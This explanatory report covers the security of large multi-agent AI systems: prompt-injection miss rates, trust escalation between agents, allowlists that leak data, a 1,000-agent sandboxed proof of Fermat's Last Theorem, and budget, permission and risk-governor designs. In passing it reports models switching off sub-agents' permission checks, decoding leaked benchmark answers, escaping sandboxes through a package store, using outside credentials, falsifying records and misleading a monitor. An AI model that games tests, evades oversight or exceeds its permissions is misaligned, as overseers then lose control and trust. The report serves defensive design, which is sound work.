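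Two of Anthropic's safeguards also interfered with each other. A classifier in Fable 5.1 passes suspected hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The requests that went to Opus 4.8 may have contained the more dangerous attacks, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them all. Even so, a safeguard against malicious users probably made the product easier for outsiders to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

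Filters also differ a lot in quality. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of cases without filters, 7.6% with the original filters and 1.4% with improved ones. Knowing that a product has a filter is therefore not enough to judge how well it is protected. Anthropic described a 1% success rate as "meaningful risk".

### The effect of numbers

Let *p* be the chance that the defences miss a single attack, and *n* the number of attacks they face. If the misses are independent, the chance of stopping all *n* attacks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one miss is

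P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 1,000, this gives the 63% from the earlier example of an agent with memory. The chance passes 50% at 693 attacks, or at 19 attacks if *p* is the 3.77% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Here *n* is the number of attacks, and most web pages contain none. If the official's 1,000 document readers each read ten pages and one page in a thousand is hostile, the tree meets ten attacks. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 1% at the lower miss rate and 32% at the higher one. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of pages that are hostile, and it probably differs greatly between a transport authority's website and a forum where anyone can post.

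The formula also applies without an attacker, because an agent can keep trying on its own, as the OpenAI agents of July 2026 did for days. If an agent tries ten overeager actions and auto mode has an independent 17% chance of missing each, there is an 84% chance that at least one gets through.

Real misses are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Some cases were evidently much harder to break than others, and further attempts at the hard ones mostly failed. The formula therefore overstates how quickly repeated attempts succeed.

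Anthropic's experiments on groups of identical agents showed that copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same text, which is another reason their failures are not independent. Suppose 1,000 copies read the same page, and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying an instruction hidden in it. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one obeys is 63%, but the chance that more than three do is only about 2%. If they always fail together, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 obey, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is one in both cases.

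Whether independent or shared failures are worse depends on the harm. If a single agent leaking a password would be catastrophic, independent failures are worse because they make at least one leak much more likely. If the system can withstand a few bad agents but not a thousand, shared failures are worse. Shared failures also leave no healthy copies to notice the problem.

An attacker can make shared failures far more likely than 0.1%. Anyone can rent the same model, try hundreds of pages on it in private and publish only the one that works. The 0.1% is an average over many attacks, while the official's agents would face one already selected for success. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. Using a different model for each agent would help, but perhaps less than a developer might hope, since Gray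 Swan found many attacks that worked across models.

A single agent could instead open each page for the whole tree of agents. This would reduce the number of exposures, but every other agent would then depend on that agent's report.

### When a report gets more trust than the page

Suppose the Stockholm agent reads a web page with the false claim that researchers must register any comparison of road charges on a certain website. A filter that checks the page might detect its odd address or an instruction in hidden text. But the agent reports only that comparisons require registration, so the orchestrator receives the claim from an agent it started itself, without the address or the original wording. If the developer has set the filters to treat reports as internal messages, nothing checks the claim before the orchestrator acts on it. With two more levels in the tree, the claim passes through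 two more summaries and looks even more like an established fact.

Anthropic calls this risk trust escalation, and it can also pass down from an orchestrator to its sub-agents. A sub-agent starts from the orchestrator's message much as it would from a user's request, so an instruction that has fooled the orchestrator could reach the next ten agents with the user's apparent authority. Opus 5.5's weakness with pasted text makes this more worrying, but that finding concerns text from people, and a model might treat an orchestrator's message differently.

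Restricting reports to structured facts helps, but a field that accepts only numbers can still contain a wrong one, and the official also needs some explanation. Another remedy is to give each report the trust level of the least trusted page it draws on. The orchestrator could then mention the registration rule in its answer but could not register anything.

This second idea is a form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules to its use. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft developed such a system, FIDES, to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning without relying on a classifier's estimate. But nearly every agent in a research tree has read an untrusted page, so almost everything may end up with the lowest trust level. The developer then has to decide who can raise that level.

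Filters also have to cover every agent in the tree. While monitoring its internal use, Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. The model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. These cases and other ways of working around restrictions together made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, which could still be up to 100 per million. A developer can close this gap by preventing agents from changing the setting.

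### A test whose answers were online

Agents can also go wrong on the web when no page contains an attack. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, with a blocklist to keep agents off pages that leaked the answers. An improved check later found that some answers had come from leaks anyway. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports 3 such cases in its best single-agent run and 11 in the multi-agent run. The test has 1,266 questions, so the rates were 0.24% and 0.87%, about 3.7 times as high in the multi-agent run.

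This difference is suggestive, but it rests on only 14 cases. If both set-ups were equally likely to produce a leaked answer, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The comparison also may not be quite fair, because Anthropic's original check missed the 3 single-agent cases. A team typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, so a leak rate 3.7 times as high may simply reflect more searching. Whatever the reason, the official would still face the higher rate when using a team.

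In one case reported by The Decoder, Opus 4.6 inferred that its question might come from a benchmark and tried to find which one. It went through known benchmarks, checking 122 questions from one before ruling it out, and sent sub-agents to search for BrowseComp. It found the encrypted answers, but its web tool couldn't handle the file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decoded all 1,266 answers.

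None of the filters described above fits this case well. An injection filter checks for instructions from outsiders, but the idea came from the model. An action filter would have checked searches, a download and some code, which are all normal for a research agent. The blocklist failed because an agent needs to find only one copy of the answers that isn't on the list.

Anthropic updated the blocklist and reran the 11 multi-agent questions. The agents still got 8 right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The leaks therefore hardly affected the result, and the agents apparently hadn't needed the shortcut for most of these questions. The update protects only against copies that Anthropic has already found, not ones uploaded later.

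### What an allowlist permits

An allowlist avoids the problem of endless copies because it permits only what someone has approved. But the security company PromptArmor showed that data could leave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, through an approved address (Willison, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, 2026).

The allowlist worked as written, but its designers had thought of it as a list of safe destinations. Anthropic now recommends treating an allowlist as a "capability grant", because an agent allowed to contact a service for one purpose can use every function the service offers, including any that send data to third parties.

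In a similar case, agents turned OpenAI's package store into a message board and a route to the internet. A developer who checked only whether the store was trustworthy would have approved it, because OpenAI ran it.

Suppose the official approves the websites of four transport authorities. If one site has a public comment form, the agents can publish text, and if another lets visitors share files, they can send files to strangers. The official therefore has to work out what an agent could do on each site, which changes whenever the site adds a feature. Limiting the agents to reading pages would remove much of the danger, though even a request for a page can carry some information out.

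Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem by checking whose session each request belongs to as well as where it is going. It also noticed that its well-tested standard isolation software had held up while the part it had written itself had failed, which is a reason to use existing tools for containment where possible. Even so, a fixed rule can fail if the program that applies it is faulty or if the designer did not foresee what needed forbidding.

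### The case for filters

Anthropic itself points out many of these weaknesses but still uses filters throughout its products, mainly because they reduce harm. In the browser test, 29 attempts succeeded without filters and none did with them. Most people who use agents will never face an attacker with 200 attempts and a copy of their set-up, so a filter that stops common attacks protects them from most of the harm they are likely to encounter.

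Isolation can't replace content checks. If an official wants an agent to answer email, the agent needs access to the mailbox and permission to send. A sandbox that allows both can't distinguish a polite reply from a message that gives away the mayor's diary, so a person or a program has to read the message. Isolation is also insufficient for a research agent on the open web, which can't do its work from a short list of approved sites if nobody knows in advance where the best study is.

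Isolation can also hide problems. Companies that tried Anthropic's Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor the agent's activity. The virtual machine that contained the agent also blocked their software. Anthropic now lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring. A filter inside the isolated environment can monitor activity that outside software can't.

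Anthropic filters both incoming text and actions, so an attack has to get past both filters. Suppose the first misses 12.8% of attempts, as in the harshest coding test, and the second misses 17%. Then 2.2% of attempts succeed if the filters' misses are independent, and 12.8% succeed if the second filter misses everything the first one missed. The true figure is probably somewhere between. The 17% is the miss rate for overeager actions, which may be easier or harder to catch than injected ones.

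Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Two classifiers built on the same model may both be misled by the same well-written lie, as one of Anthropic's monitors was by Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. A classifier and a withheld password are much less likely to fail for the same reason. Layers can also save users' attention by leaving them fewer decisions to get right. Permission requests in Claude Code fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox.

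### What a filter can guarantee

A filter that applies a fixed rule can give only a narrow guarantee. For example, if the filter works correctly and agents have no other route to the network, an allowlist guarantees that they contact only the listed addresses, but it does not limit what they do there.

Tests can only estimate a classifier's error rate, even when they find no errors. In the browser test, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But there were ten attempts on each of 110 scenarios, and if each scenario counts only once, the limit rises to about 2.7%. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who studies the new filters and adapts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection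 may never be fully solved.

A filter therefore makes a failure less likely but can't limit the damage, which depends on what the agent can access. For this reason Anthropic advises developers to restrict the environment first and then use filters to steer what the agent does inside it. If the official's agents never have access to the mayor's files, a page that gets past every filter can still spoil the report on Stockholm, but it can't make the agents leak those files.

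## A thousand agents in closed sandboxes

Anthropic followed this advice in an experiment published on November 9, 2026. It put 1,000 agents in sandboxes without internet access, had software check what they did, and asked them for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could verify. They finished in 28.7 hours.

The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. To formalise the proof, someone has to rewrite it in a language such as Lean, including every step a human author would skip as obvious.

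### The first formal proof

Anthropic's agents had already done this once. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, which the company published in September, describes how dozens of agents produced a proof in 11 days in August, using about 6 billion output tokens and writing 13 million lines of Lean. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed them, sometimes told them which part to do next but supplied no mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a five-year project to formalise the theorem by a more modern route. In the full title of his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he acknowledged that the company "has beaten me to it", and he congratulated Anthropic in the post.

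The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to a platform that Chen, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prove2Me*. The platform kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements its proof relied on. Any agent could split a hard statement into parts, and the others could look up which parts were ready to prove. Each proof had its own file, so many agents could work without editing the same text.

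Agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example from the last morning, when one agent approved a false lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof). Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Copies of a model are poor checks on each other when they make the same mistakes, but here the counterexample showed that the lemma was false, whichever agent found it. If every agent had missed the mistake, they would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

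Even with Lean, the platform's "Proved" label needed a further check. Prove2Me tested each proof assuming that the statements it relied on were true. If statement A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass without a real proof of either. Anthropic therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems as one project outside the platform. It also ran two external checking tools, one of which confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem and not a slightly different one. The agents were careful not to treat the label as final. When a colleague asked whether the theorem was finished, one replied that it was proved on the platform, "pending the independent re-check".

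They were much worse at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but they finished it that evening. Another step, estimated at "weeks", took two hours and sixteen minutes. A developer who set budgets from these estimates would have allowed far too much.

### The November task

For the second run, Anthropic removed both Prove2Me and the researcher. According to Martin, it gave the agents 60 statements to prove: the theorem itself and 59 milestones toward it. It also gave them a one-line description of each statement, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas that agents had proved in August.

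One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to divide the work and told the helpers to ask if a task was unclear, but otherwise let the agents organise themselves. The software that ran the team sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time remained, about one every hour and a half.

Each agent had a command line, a file editor, Lean, and Mathlib, the Lean community's library of proofs. Anthropic installed these in the sandboxes beforehand, so the agents didn't need a package store like the one OpenAI's agents had misused.

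The agents shared a Git repository, which stores code and its history, and a database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. An agent wrote a proof on its own branch of the repository, checked it with Lean and asked to merge it into the main branch, where a grader checked it again. Databases of this kind can check whether a task is free and assign it in a single operation, so when two agents try to claim the same task at once, only one succeeds. Without this, a thousand identical agents would probably start on the same attractive problem.

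### Why one machine was not enough

Anthropic had first tried putting all the agents on one shared machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

Checking large proofs takes a lot of computing power. A clean build of the August proof takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. If 100 agents shared that machine equally, each would have about one core and 5 gigabytes of memory.

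These failures resemble the overloads caused by the Morris worm and by OpenAI's agents on July 4, but no agent had to do anything wrong to cause them. A cap on tokens wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a short command can start a very long build. To fix this, Anthropic gave each agent its own small virtual machine, so an agent that fills its disk stops only itself. All 1,000 agents still depend on the same database and repository, however.

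### What each safety layer could catch

The August proof is public on GitHub, so an agent stuck on a milestone could have looked for the answer there if it had an internet connection, much as the July agents looked for answers on Hugging Face. The sandbox prevented this regardless of the agent's intent. Each sandbox had a single connection, to a gateway that passed requests to the Claude model, the repository and the database.

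The sandbox couldn't protect the repository and the database, because the agents needed to use them. An agent might try to delete another's claims, for example, or overwrite finished proofs. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, so it had a chance to block such actions. It would be less likely to catch a harmful plan made of ordinary-looking steps, or a database note that gave other agents bad advice.

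An offline monitor also reviewed every action. Offline review can connect steps that look harmless individually, such as several agents' notes about how to get around the grader. But it checks actions after they happen, so some damage may already be done. It is most useful if someone can act on its findings while the agents are still running.

The gateway could also serve as an emergency stop. Every agent needed it to reach the model, so closing it would prevent all 1,000 from choosing another action. Like the two background programs Ash left behind, programs the agents had already started could keep running inside the sandboxes until someone shut down the virtual machines too.

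The shared services needed the closest inspection. If the database or repository server had its own internet connection, an agent could try to get out through it, as OpenAI's agents did through the package store. The database also served as a message board, though Anthropic had provided it and could read it. A bad idea could spread through it to 999 helpers without any of them seeing a web page.

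Anthropic had good reason to use several layers, even with a better-behaved model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. At the new rate, about 31 of 1,000 agents in such scenarios would still do this. Suspicion of being tested also appeared in the model's output more often than in that of other recent Claude models, so its behaviour in real work may be worse than these tests suggest.

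False alarms also add up across a large team. Anthropic reported that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of commands. At that rate, a thousand agents running 500 commands each would hit 2,000 mistaken blocks over 28.7 hours, or more than one a minute. A blocked agent can usually try another command, but alerting a person each time would be unworkable, and ending the agent's task each time would soon shrink the team. The classifier Anthropic built for its test environments in August alerts a person and ends the task, but it looks only for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, which should be much rarer.

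Building such defences also takes people. Dey, a journalist who covered Anthropic's August announcement, reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. That figure is for the whole company, but it gives some idea of the staffing a smaller developer would struggle to match.

### How much the larger team helped

The November run was about nine times as fast as the August one and used a third as many output tokens.

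| | August | November |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Research model comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Shared database |
| Human direction | Occasional | None during the run |

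At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens, the November run's output would cost a customer about $80,000. This excludes the cost of input tokens, a thousand virtual machines, monitoring and the earlier failed runs.

The improvement should not be credited entirely to the number of agents, because the November team also had a newer model and a much better starting point. In August, the agents had to work out which intermediate results they needed, and they spent part of their effort on statements that turned out to be false. The November agents started with 59 milestones and 47 finished lemmas. The August proof had also been public since early September, so a model trained on sufficiently recent text could have learned from it, even if a sandbox kept its agents from looking it up.

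Judging by their token counts, the thousand November agents probably weren't especially busy. They used two billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or about 70,000 per agent per hour. The August agents each wrote at least 230,000 or so an hour, assuming "dozens" means no more than 99. The November agents may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean builds, assignments from the lead or other agents' results. A few hundred agents might have done the job nearly as fast.

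Anthropic could test the effect of team size by giving teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model and starting material. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) did something similar on a smaller scale, comparing 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with matched budgets. Adding agents helped only on certain tasks that divide well into parts, and could make results much worse on tasks that involved many tools and had to be done step by step. The study's statistical model explained only about half of the variation in performance, so a developer would still have to test the task at hand. A long proof is close to ideal for a large team, because an agent can use a lemma's statement before another agent has finished proving it.

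### What ordinary work lacks

Anthropic calls the run a "toy experiment" and concludes that teams of agents can reach ambitious goals within carefully designed safety boundaries. The run supports this for work like the proof, since the agents finished a very large job without internet access and with every command checked. It is weaker evidence about how well the safety layers would withstand an attack, because no hostile web page could reach the agents.

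Anthropic also chose the number of agents and set a time limit, so it could estimate the maximum cost before the run started. Many products instead let the model decide how many sub-agents to spawn. The Fermat run didn't give agents that choice, so it doesn't test whether they can avoid spawning too many, which was a problem in Anthropic's early research system.

Lean made the result unusually easy to trust. It accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive the agent is, and a correct proof is valid however the agent found it. An agent with a valid Lean proof therefore has little reason to falsify its records the way some of the July agents did. No comparable tool can check the city official's report on road charges. A program could confirm that a figure appears on the page the report cites, but not that London's and Stockholm's figures measure the same thing.

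Even in mathematics, the computer checks only part of what people want from a proof. In an assessment Anthropic requested, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the August proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. It also called the proof unreadable as mathematics. The November proof is much shorter, so it probably contains less repetition, but Lean would have accepted either proof.

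Anthropic also knew that the main task was possible, because its agents had already completed it. The Fermat run therefore largely lacked the pressure that unsolved exercises put on OpenAI's July agents. Anthropic could recreate that pressure by adding a few false milestones, then check whether agents report them, keep trying or look for weaknesses in the grader. The August agents did report false statements and correct them, which is encouraging, but they were free to rewrite the intermediate steps.

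Some programming work comes fairly close to these conditions. A developer can install the necessary libraries and set the number of agents in advance, and can write tests that catch many mistakes. Agents working on a customer's live systems need more access, and nobody can write a test for every way they might do harm.

The official's research needs the web, but perhaps not every agent does. A few agents with read-only access could collect the pages, and a larger team could then analyse the copies in closed sandboxes. OpenAI's mathematics agents used a stored copy of the internet in a similar way. Sharing copies would also reduce the load on the transport authorities' websites, since the agents would download each page once instead of a thousand times. A malicious page could still mislead the team, but agents in the closed sandboxes couldn't send the mayor's files to a stranger. The official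 would lose some flexibility, because an agent that found a reference to a study that hadn't been collected would have to ask for it and wait.

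## Limits on spawning, spending and authority

When the model can decide how many sub-agents to start, the surrounding software has to limit how many agents run, what they spend and what they are allowed to do. The model couldn't make that decision in the Fermat run.

### One budget for the whole tree

Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, a guide for developers who use Claude, that an agent nobody is watching "has no natural stopping point on cost". Avilla gives the example of a coding agent that keeps retrying an unreliable test until morning. Without a spending limit, the owner learns the cost only when the invoice arrives.

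A spending cap on each agent works badly when agents can start others, because each new agent adds its own allowance to the total. If the city official allows every agent $5, the tree of 1,111 agents from the earlier example can spend up to $5,555. If the document readers each start ten more, the limit rises to $55,555.

A shared budget can limit total spending no matter how many agents there are. The official gives the orchestrator $50. Each agent can spend from its balance or pass some of it to its sub-agents, but the total it spends and passes on can't exceed what it received. If the software enforces this rule for every agent, the whole tree spends at most $50.

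The $50 budget also discourages large trees of agents. At the earlier cost of $8 per agent, it covers six, so the orchestrator would do better to fully fund a few agents than to give 1,111 agents about 4.5 cents each.

A developer can let all the agents draw on one shared budget instead of dividing the money in advance. Money then isn't left unused with an agent that finished early, but a single agent stuck in a loop can spend the whole budget. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a shared budget for Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents. It covers model use, web searches and running time, and has no separate caps for individual agents. Docker's *Budget*, a guide to agent software, describes how a developer can set one limit for a whole run and also give particular agents their own budgets.

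Spending can exceed Anthropic's cap because the service checks the total before each request to a model and lets requests already under way finish. Each agent can therefore overshoot by one request. In Anthropic's example, spending under a 50-cent cap reaches 53 cents. The excess could be much larger with a main agent and 25 sub-agents. If each had just sent Fable 5.2 a prompt of 200,000 uncached tokens when spending reached the cap, those prompts alone would add $41.60.

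When a session reaches its cap, it pauses and keeps its files and history. The official can then raise the cap and let the agents continue, which wastes far less than ending the session partway through.

These budgets are optional, and Anthropic's can't be added to a session that started without one. They also cover only one session at a time, so a scheduled agent with a $20 cap that runs daily can spend $600 in a 30-day month. Docker likewise gives every new session a fresh budget. An agent that can start new sessions, not just sub-agents within its own, may therefore be able to get around the limit.

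### Depth, number and lifetime

A spending cap does little to limit the number of agents when each one is cheap. The software can limit the number directly by blocking new agents. In OpenClaw, for example, an agent at the lowest permitted level doesn't get the tool for starting others.

Products differ in what they limit by default. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* sets out the rules for Managed Agents, and OpenAI sets out the rules for its programming interface (API), which developers use to build their own products. The table lists both sets of rules as of November 2026 and OpenClaw's rules as of October.

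| Product | Default limits | What they leave open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| OpenAI's API | 3 sub-agents running at once across the whole tree | Depth and total number |
| Claude Managed Agents | 25 sub-agents at a time, one level deep | Spending, and agents in background workflows |
| OpenClaw | 5 active sub-agents per agent, five levels deep | Size of the whole tree |

Like any cap on how many agents run at once, OpenAI's limit slows the official's tree of agents but doesn't reduce the total number. The job that took nine hours with twenty sub-agents at a time would take about two and a half days with three, and the official may need the answer by the next day.

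All 3,906 agents from the earlier calculation could be active at once because, according to OpenClaw, each agent that starts others has its own allowance. A separate setting limits each parent to eight sub-agents running at a time, but it has no effect by default because a parent can't have more than five.

A single counter for the whole tree would close both gaps. If the official set its limit to 50, the software would refuse to start a 51st sub-agent, whichever agent made the request. But an early branch can use up the allowance before a more useful one begins.

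Agents can also waste a lot of time without starting any others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a workspace. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. Each spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

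A one-hour limit on the search would have prevented this, but limits on depth or number couldn't have. When Codex starts a worker for each row of a table, it limits each worker to 30 minutes unless the user changes the setting. But a time limit can cut off good work, and agents' estimates in the Fermat project suggest that they may be poor at choosing one themselves.

### Why a sub-agent shouldn't have more authority than its parent

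Suppose the official lets the orchestrator read websites but not send email. If the orchestrator could start a sub-agent with an email tool, it could get around this restriction by telling the sub-agent what to send. The software should therefore give each sub-agent only permissions that its parent has. This rule applies at every level, so no agent in the tree can have permissions that the official didn't give the orchestrator.

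Reid and colleagues also recommend narrowing permissions at each step. A document reader might only need to read one website. If an attacker takes control of that reader through a hostile page, the attacker gains very little. Document readers make up 1,000 of the official's 1,111 agents. The consensus report from the 2026 international meeting in Singapore similarly calls for permissions that fit the current task and explicit approval for any increase.

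This slows the work. A reader that finds an important study behind a login has to ask the agent above it for access, and that agent may have to ask the official. If that happens often, the official will be tempted to approve broad access at the start.

An agent with narrow permissions can still get around them by asking an agent with broader permissions, which treats the request as legitimate. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because they tend to accept what another agent passes on, and recommend checking before every sensitive action that the person in charge has authorised it. This also catches changes to permissions made during a task. If that person withdraws access to a mailbox at noon, an agent that started at eleven should lose it then.

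Narrow permissions can also be dangerous in combination. If one agent can read the mayor's files and another can post on public websites, the pair can leak the files, so the official has to consider what all the agents could do together.

Current products mostly copy authority from parent to child, and developers have to narrow it themselves:

- In the API, OpenAI gives every agent in the tree access to all the tools in the developer's request.
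- In Codex, choices the user made during a session pass to each new sub-agent, even if that sub-agent's own settings differ. According to OpenAI, these include switching off approval requests, so a careless choice can spread down the tree.
- In OpenClaw, an agent can have its own logins, but the shared ones always remain available as a fallback. OpenClaw has no setting that prevents this.

In Managed Agents, a developer can give each prepared sub-agent its own tools, although all the agents share a sandbox, its files and the stored credentials. In one of Anthropic's examples, a research sub-agent can use GitHub but the lead agent can't. This breaks the strict rule, but there is a fairly good reason for it, since the developer approved the sub-agent's access in advance and the lead, which reads all the sub-agents' reports, is safer without it. The lead can still ask the sub-agent to use GitHub,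 however, so the confused deputy problem remains.

### Identity and delegation records

A transport authority that receives a request from the Stockholm agent can't tell who sent the agent or what it may do. A delegation record would list the agent, its parent, the person they work for, what the agent is allowed to do and when that permission ends. A trusted service would sign the record so that the agent couldn't change it.

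The authority's website could then follow the chain from the Stockholm agent up to the official. If any agent had passed on a permission it didn't have, the website would refuse the request. The Singapore report recommends credentials that cover limited actions, expire and can't be passed on by the agent. It points out that many sub-agents exist too briefly for permanent credentials, so the system has to issue temporary ones.

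Every running copy of an agent needs its own identity. If a thousand sub-agents share a login, a website's operator can see from the log that someone used the account, but not which sub-agent it was. OpenAI's API gives each sub-agent a name that shows its ancestry, such as "/root/reviewer/tester". This helps a developer read the logs, but an outside website can't verify the name unless it is signed.

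Good records don't always identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable. If a thousand agents overload a website with a dozen requests each, the records can show which agents took part, but no single request caused the overload.

Agents' identities also have to be traceable to people. On Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. If a website allowed each agent ten requests, anyone could get more by registering more agents. The official's cap of $5 per agent has the same weakness. The remedy in both cases is a limit shared by all of one person's agents.

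### A shared budget for risk

Permissions determine which actions each agent can take, but they don't limit the total risk from a tree of agents. Suppose 50 agents each take one action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, and each action has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one action causes serious harm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

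Limiting each of 50 actions to a 0.02% risk of causing harm keeps the total risk within 1%, because the chance that at least one causes harm can't be greater than the sum of the individual chances. This holds even if the agents tend to fail together.

In September 2026, a paper applied this arithmetic to agent trees. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes that agents should be free to reason, write drafts and start sub-agents inside a sandbox. They draw on a common risk budget only when they want to do something irreversible. A separate program, the governor, keeps the account:

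1. The owner defines the harm to prevent and sets a total risk budget, say 1%. Every agent starts with abilities that can't cause that harm.
2. When an agent wants to take an irreversible action, it sends the governor a request. The governor records the agent, its ancestry and the exact action, so that no agent can change them afterwards.
3. The governor applies fixed rules, such as a ban on certain destinations. If the request breaks one, the governor refuses it or asks a person to narrow it.
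4. If the request passes, the governor sets an upper limit on the chance of harm, using everything it knows, including how this request came to be chosen.
5. If that figure is larger than the remaining budget, the governor refuses or asks for a safer version.
6. Otherwise, it deducts the risk and authorises one action in a single operation, so two agents can't spend the same part of the budget.
7. The governor gives no refund once the action has begun, even if nothing goes wrong. Another attempt needs a new request.

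A person's approval doesn't bypass the governor. It creates a new request, which goes through the same checks and uses the same budget.

Let δ be the total budget and a₁, a₂ and so on the amounts the governor deducts. If each amount is a valid upper limit on the risk of its action, then

P(any harm) ≤ expected value of (a₁ + a₂ + …) ≤ δ

The first step adds up the individual risks, and the second holds because the governor never lets the deductions exceed δ. The result applies to a tree of any shape and doesn't assume that failures are independent, so the owner doesn't have to predict how many agents there will be.

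### What the simulations tested

Wang tested the proposal with simulations and calculations, not with real agents. In the main simulation, a parent scored several drafts of varying quality and acted on the one with the highest score, but the scores were imperfect. The risk budget was 5% and each action used 1%. Each extra draft required a small amount of computation.

The parent could consider at most five drafts under a rule that counted every draft against the risk budget. When only the chosen draft counted, fourteen worked best. Wang used 100,000 simulated episodes to find these numbers and another 100,000 to compare them. The average benefit rose 5.75%, from 0.697 to 0.737.

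The direction of this result follows from the set-up, because a parent that may consider fourteen drafts can still stop at five. The size of the effect depends on how much the drafts cost and how informative they are. If agents' scores were only weakly related to quality, extra drafts would mainly add to the computing bill.

Wang also calculated the chance of harm when agents pass their authority to act on to other agents. At a 0.5% risk per agent, the chance of harm somewhere in the tree of agents is 1.23% if each agent gives authority to 0.6 others on average. It rises to 9.68% at an average of one and 51.86% at 1.4. At 1.4, making each agent 500 times safer only reduces the chance to 51.10%, because about half of such trees never stop growing, and an endless series of risky actions eventually causes harm.

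Real trees stop growing, so the official shouldn't expect these exact figures, but the calculation still helps in deciding where to be strict. If each agent with authority produces three candidates, the chain tends to die out as long as fewer than a third of them also receive authority. The official can therefore allow many drafts and sub-agents while letting very few act.

### Who estimates the risk

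The guarantee depends on the estimates in step 4, and Wang doesn't show how to obtain them. A trained model could supply them, but Wang warns that unfamiliar conditions or a deliberate attack could make them wrong. The proposal forbids agents from certifying their own requests. A copy of the agent's model would be a poor source of estimates, since it might miss the same dangers as the agent.

An estimator that is right on average can still understate the risk of the requests that reach the governor. Suppose half of all possible requests are harmless, half have a 2% chance of causing harm, and the estimator assigns 1% to every request. If agents mostly handle the harmless ones in the sandbox and send the difficult ones to the governor, nearly every request the governor receives has a 2% risk. A 5% budget then allows five actions with a combined risk of up to 10%. The governor therefore has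 to account for how requests were chosen.

Very small risks are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than 0.02% of the time, a developer would need about 15,000 independent trials with no failures. Few companies have that much relevant data on actions such as deleting a customer's database. If they guess the risks instead, the total that the governor calculates will be no more reliable than those guesses.

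The governor also depends on a working sandbox, because it counts reasoning and drafting as zero risk, on the assumption that they can't cause the specified harm. The OpenAI agents in the July incident escaped their sandbox through a shared package store, and a risk account would not have recorded any of that until it was too late. Agents can also use unlimited computing power while drafting, so Wang's system still needs a separate spending cap.

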